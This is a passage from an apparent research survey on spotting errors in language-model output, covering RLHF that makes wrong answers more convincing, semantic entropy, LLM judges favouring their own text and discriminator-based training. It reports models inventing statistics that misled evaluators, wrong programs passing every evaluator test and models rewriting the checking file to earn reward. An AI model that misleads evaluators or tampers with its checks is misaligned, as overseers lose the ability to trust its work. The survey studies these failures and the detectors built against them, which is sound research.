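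Wen and colleagues designed the training reward to approximate human judgment instead of measuring correctness. For the questions, they tried one reward model based on people's judgments of similar arguments and another based on general chat preferences. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because their evaluators typically wrote only two or three simple tests.

| Task and reward | Wrong answers approved, before | Wrong answers approved, after | Mistaken verdicts, before | Mistaken verdicts, after |
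|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more answers after training, although the share of correct answers barely changed. The approval rates for wrong answers cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so easier questions can't explain the increase. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than guessing after training.

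Before training, the question-answering model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which made its mistakes obvious. After training, its arguments were more consistent, and evaluators found its invented evidence more convincing. In one case it made up economic statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. The programming model wrote tangled code with fewer helper functions, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. Some of its wrong programs passed every test the evaluators wrote.

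When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models gave more correct answers and their errors misled people far less often. The flawed reward therefore explains the misleading errors better than reinforcement learning itself does. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how preference data can cause a related failure, in which a trained model agrees with users uncritically.

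The researchers also tried to detect the errors with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. A similar probe had reached an AUROC of 0.993 on flawed programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them. In this study, the probe did little better than guessing on the incorrect programs.

Wen and colleagues did not test whether an origin detector could separate the convincing wrong answers from right ones, and nobody else seems to have done so. There is little reason to expect that it could, because preference training probably changes the style of right and wrong answers alike. A detector such as ReMoDetect, which is built from a reward model, might score both higher. Researchers could test this by computing the detector's AUROC for errors on right and wrong answers to the same questions, before and after preference training.

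### Semantic entropy

One statistical way to check for errors directly is to ask a model the same question several times and measure how much its answers differ in meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, designed such a method to detect what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next. For example, when a model was asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets, it sometimes gave the right variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, KRAS G12D.

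A simple count of different wordings would not work, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. The program therefore samples about ten answers and uses a language model to check whether each pair of answers implies one another. Answers that do so go into the same group. In the simplest version, which *HalluScan* (2026) also uses, the semantic entropy is

$$H=-\sum_{k} p_k\ln p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$. If all ten answers mean the same thing, $H$ is 0. If six name G12C and four name G12D, $H$ is about 0.67. If all ten mean something different, it reaches its maximum of ln 10, or about 2.30.

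Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of task and model, covering trivia, biomedical questions and mathematical word problems. Its average AUROC for detecting errors was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy, which also counts differences in wording. A classifier trained on the models' internal states scored 0.687 and did worse on questions from a collection it wasn't trained on.

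Suppose an overseer has time to check only 30 of the 100 medical answers. Picking them at random would catch about 6 of the 20 wrong ones. Picking them with a method that has an AUROC of 0.69 would catch about 10, and an AUROC of 0.79 would raise that to about 13. These two estimates assume that the scores of right and wrong answers follow normal curves with the same spread.

For longer texts, the researchers had a model split GPT-4's biographies into single claims, write questions that each claim would answer, and answer those questions again. They then measured disagreement for each claim. This avoids counting a difference in topic as disagreement, since one biography may begin with a person's family and another with their career.

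Grouping answers by meaning can go wrong too. A model was asked when a television service had launched, and it gave only the year in one answer and the full date in others. The program treated these as different meanings and wrongly predicted a confabulation.

A more serious weakness is that a model can give the same wrong answer every time. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't help with such errors, which can come from misconceptions in the training data. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets, when all the sampled answers to a question agreed, they were wrong nearly half the time. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) found that the share of wrong answers with no disagreement ranged from 39% to 99% across seven datasets. Preference training might make this worse by making a model's answers less varied.

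Token probabilities can help in some of these cases. In six of the seven datasets, when all the answers agreed, the model was typically less certain of its tokens if the answers were wrong. But 21% to 56% of the unanimous wrong answers had lower token uncertainty than the typical right answer. The model's tendency to be less certain when wrong also suggests that using an origin detector to look for errors could backfire. A detector based on average log-likelihood treats improbable tokens as a sign of human writing, so it might rate a model's uncertain and often wrong answers as less machine-like.

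Comparing an answer with its source also has limits. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) tested a method that flags an answer when its embedding is too far from the source's. The method perfectly separated faithful answers from artificial errors made by swapping answers between questions. In a test with a collection of realistic errors from chat models, it wrongly flagged every faithful answer, because the errors changed a fact but stayed close to the source in meaning.

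Researchers have tried to reduce the computation such checks need and to extend them to newer models. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes probes designed to provide a similar uncertainty signal without sampling many answers. For models that write out long reasoning, *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection* (2025) reports that grouping by meaning usually fails on the reasoning itself, so its method checks whether the reasoning and the answer are consistent.

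### Automatic judges and their own text

Developers often use language models to judge other models' answers. If a judge recognises its own writing, the statistical differences that make detection possible could also bias its verdicts. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on news summaries. When shown its own summary next to one by a person or another model, GPT-4 picked out its own 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. All three models also tended to prefer their own summaries.

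To test whether recognition caused the preference, the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to become better or worse at recognising their own text. The better a model was at recognising its own text, the more strongly it favoured its own summaries. The researchers describe this as evidence for a causal link but not proof.

A judge might favour its own text without recognising it. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites work linking self-preference to low perplexity, which suggests one possible reason. A model's own text is usually predictable to that model, so a judge that rates predictable text highly will tend to prefer its own. In effect, it would be using something like a detector's score to measure quality.

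The judge may also be right to prefer its own answer. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei et al., 2025) tested judges on mathematics, factual questions and programming tasks, whose answers can be checked. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer to a maths problem that only one of the two models had solved, it was right 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other model's was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. Both figures can be high because Qwen was rarely wrong on a problem that the other model had solved. Having judges reason at length before giving a verdict reduced the bias.

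The 86% could reflect the difficulty of the problems rather than a bias by the judge towards its own answers. A model probably finds it hard to judge a problem that it got wrong, so it might also accept another model's wrong answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's answer with an equally unsuccessful one from another model. They then subtracted the judge's average probability of choosing the replacement from its probability of choosing its own answer.

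| Judge and task | Probability of choosing its own worse answer | Excess over another model's answer, in percentage points | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 | 59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 32.9% | −4.7 | 129 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, mathematics | 54.1% | 20.0 | 20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, general knowledge | 65.4% | 23.3 | 58 |

Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained after this correction. On the kind of summaries that Panickssery and colleagues used, GPT-4 was less likely to choose its own weaker summary than a weaker summary from another model. But that test relied on GPT-5 to identify the weaker summaries, and its judgments could be biased too. Some larger models still clearly favoured their own answers, particularly on general knowledge questions.

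More recent models behave similarly in a test without any prose. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, to choose 20 ingredients for a story from a list of 200, then rate their own and one another's selections. Seven gave their own selections higher average scores, but this preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for the selections' quality and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same score.

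Labels had a clearer effect. Judges gave selections labelled as their own an average of about 4.9 out of 7, compared with 4.5 for those labelled as another model's, regardless of who had made them. All ten judges showed this bias. An overseer can avoid it by not telling judges who wrote each answer. But since the selections contained no writing by the models, the study can't show whether judges favour their own style in real answers.

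### Training a model to fool a detector

Developers can also use a detector to improve a model. They train a classifier, called a discriminator, to tell the model's answers from reference answers, and reward the model for answers that the discriminator cannot easily distinguish from the reference. This works only if matching the reference improves what the developers care about.

Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, used answers from GPT-5-Chat as the reference for smaller open models. Their training objective is

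$$\max_G\min_D\ \mathbb{E}\left[-\ln\sigma\left(D(y_{\text{ref}})-D(G(x))\right)\right]$$

Here $G(x)$ is the smaller model's answer to request $x$, $y_{\text{ref}}$ is GPT-5-Chat's answer, $D$ is the discriminator's score, and $\sigma$ turns a difference in scores into a probability, as in reward model training. The loss is 0.31 if the reference answer scores one point higher and 0.69 if the scores are equal. Training pushes the discriminator to widen the gap between the scores and the smaller model to close it.

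GPT-4o's average rating of a 14-billion-parameter model's answers rose from 50.0 to 52.1, compared with 50.6 after ordinary imitation of GPT-5-Chat's answers. GPT-5-Chat's own answers scored 51.7. In nearly all comparisons, human raters preferred the new models' answers more than half the time. The judges liked the answers more, but the main tests did not measure whether the answers were correct.

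In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) did measure correctness. Their discriminator, which they call a critic, sees an expert's answer and the model's answer to the same question, reasons about them, and either picks one as the expert's or declares a tie. The model earns the full reward if the critic picks its answer, and part of it for a tie. The two tasks were Countdown, in which the model combines four numbers to make 24, and a set of varied mathematical problems.

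| Training | Countdown, 1.5-billion-parameter model | Mathematics, 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 44.2% |
| Imitating expert answers | 40.7% | 42.3% |
| Reward from the critic | 54.4% | 57.5% |
| Reward for verified correct answers | 57.7% | 66.2% |

The critic's reward raised accuracy on both tasks, though less than checking the answers directly did. Accuracy probably rose because the critic could sometimes recognise the model's answer by its errors. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy on the mathematical problems rose from 29.6% to 41.3% when the critic reasoned before giving its verdict, but only to 35.9% when it did not.

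The critic could also help choose among the model's own answers. The researchers had the 1.5-billion-parameter model attempt each mathematical problem 16 times and used the critic to pick one answer through a knockout tournament. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 53.6%. So a classifier trained to recognise a source can help find errors, at least when errors are among the things that distinguish the model from that source.

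*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) trained a discriminator on human corrections of faulty programs, which usually change only a few tokens. A model rewarded only by this discriminator also learned to make small changes, but its corrections were no more likely to work. When the researchers gave the reward only to programs that also passed their tests, accuracy rose from 50% to 65% and the changes stayed small. A model rewarded only for passing the tests also became more accurate, but it tended to rewrite whole programs.

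### What the reference text teaches

The difference between these results depends partly on what the discriminator can notice and partly on the reference answers. If $\rho(y)$ is the probability of an answer in the reference collection and $\pi(y)$ is its probability under the model, Damani and colleagues note that the best possible discriminator gives it a score of

$$D^*(y)=\frac{\rho(y)}{\rho(y)+\pi(y)}$$

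An answer scores above 0.5 if it is more common in the reference than in the model's output, whether or not it is correct. Suppose 80% of the reference answers are right and the model is right 90% of the time. If the two sets of answers differ in no other way, a right answer scores 0.8/(0.8 + 0.9), or 0.47, and a wrong one scores 0.2/(0.2 + 0.1), or 0.67. A model trained with this score as its reward would learn to make more mistakes, until it was wrong as often as the reference.

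Checking correctness separately prevents a wrong answer from earning a reward by resembling the reference. Damani and colleagues did this by multiplying the discriminator's score by 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

The discriminator may also rely on differences that don't matter. When Damani and colleagues trained one on complete stories, it relied heavily on length, and the length of the model's stories swung widely during training. They got better results by giving the discriminator short descriptions of each story's plot, style and tone. The model's win rate against human stories, as judged by GPT-5.5, rose from 2% to 22%. A model trained only to win such comparisons did slightly better, but more than half of its stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories.

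A discriminator that stops learning causes a different problem. Suppose half of the reference answers are long, while the model writes long answers 20% of the time. The best discriminator scores long answers 0.71 and short ones 0.38, so the model's average reward is 0.45. If the discriminator never changes, the model can raise its reward to 0.71 by always writing long answers. This increases the total variation distance from the reference from 0.3 to 0.5, and the answers need not be more accurate. A retrained discriminator would score long answers 0.33 and short ones 1, which would push the model back towards the reference.

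When Ye and colleagues trained a discriminator and then kept it fixed, the model began producing answers of up to 1,300 tokens that were very different from GPT-5-Chat's after about 300 training steps. When they kept updating the discriminator, training remained stable for thousands of steps. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) builds on this method and shows that the reward depends on which of the model's answers the discriminator has learned from. Its method keeps using some comparisons throughout training to make the reward steadier, while the model continues to produce new answers.

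Continual retraining can expose cheating that an automatic test misses. In another of Damani and colleagues' tasks, a model had to solve an arithmetic puzzle but could earn the same reward by rewriting the file that checked its answer. Models trained only to pass the check cheated in more than 96% of cases. Adding a discriminator cut this to 1%, although 10% of the reference answers contained the same trick. Cheating apparently became so common in the model's output that the discriminator learned to recognise it. If most of the reference answers had also contained the trick, the discriminator would not have learned to penalise it.

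Developers can also have a model distinguish good text from bad, instead of human text from machine text. Wei, Lu and colleagues (2025) did this for Chinese holiday greetings in *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models*. They had one model write greetings whose flaws were hard to spot, and used these to improve the instructions for a language model acting as judge. They then used the judge's verdicts to train a small model. Human experts rated 95.0% of its greetings for major holidays as excellent, up from 57.6% before training. Ordinary training on example greetings reached 90.0%, so most of the gain did not require a judge.
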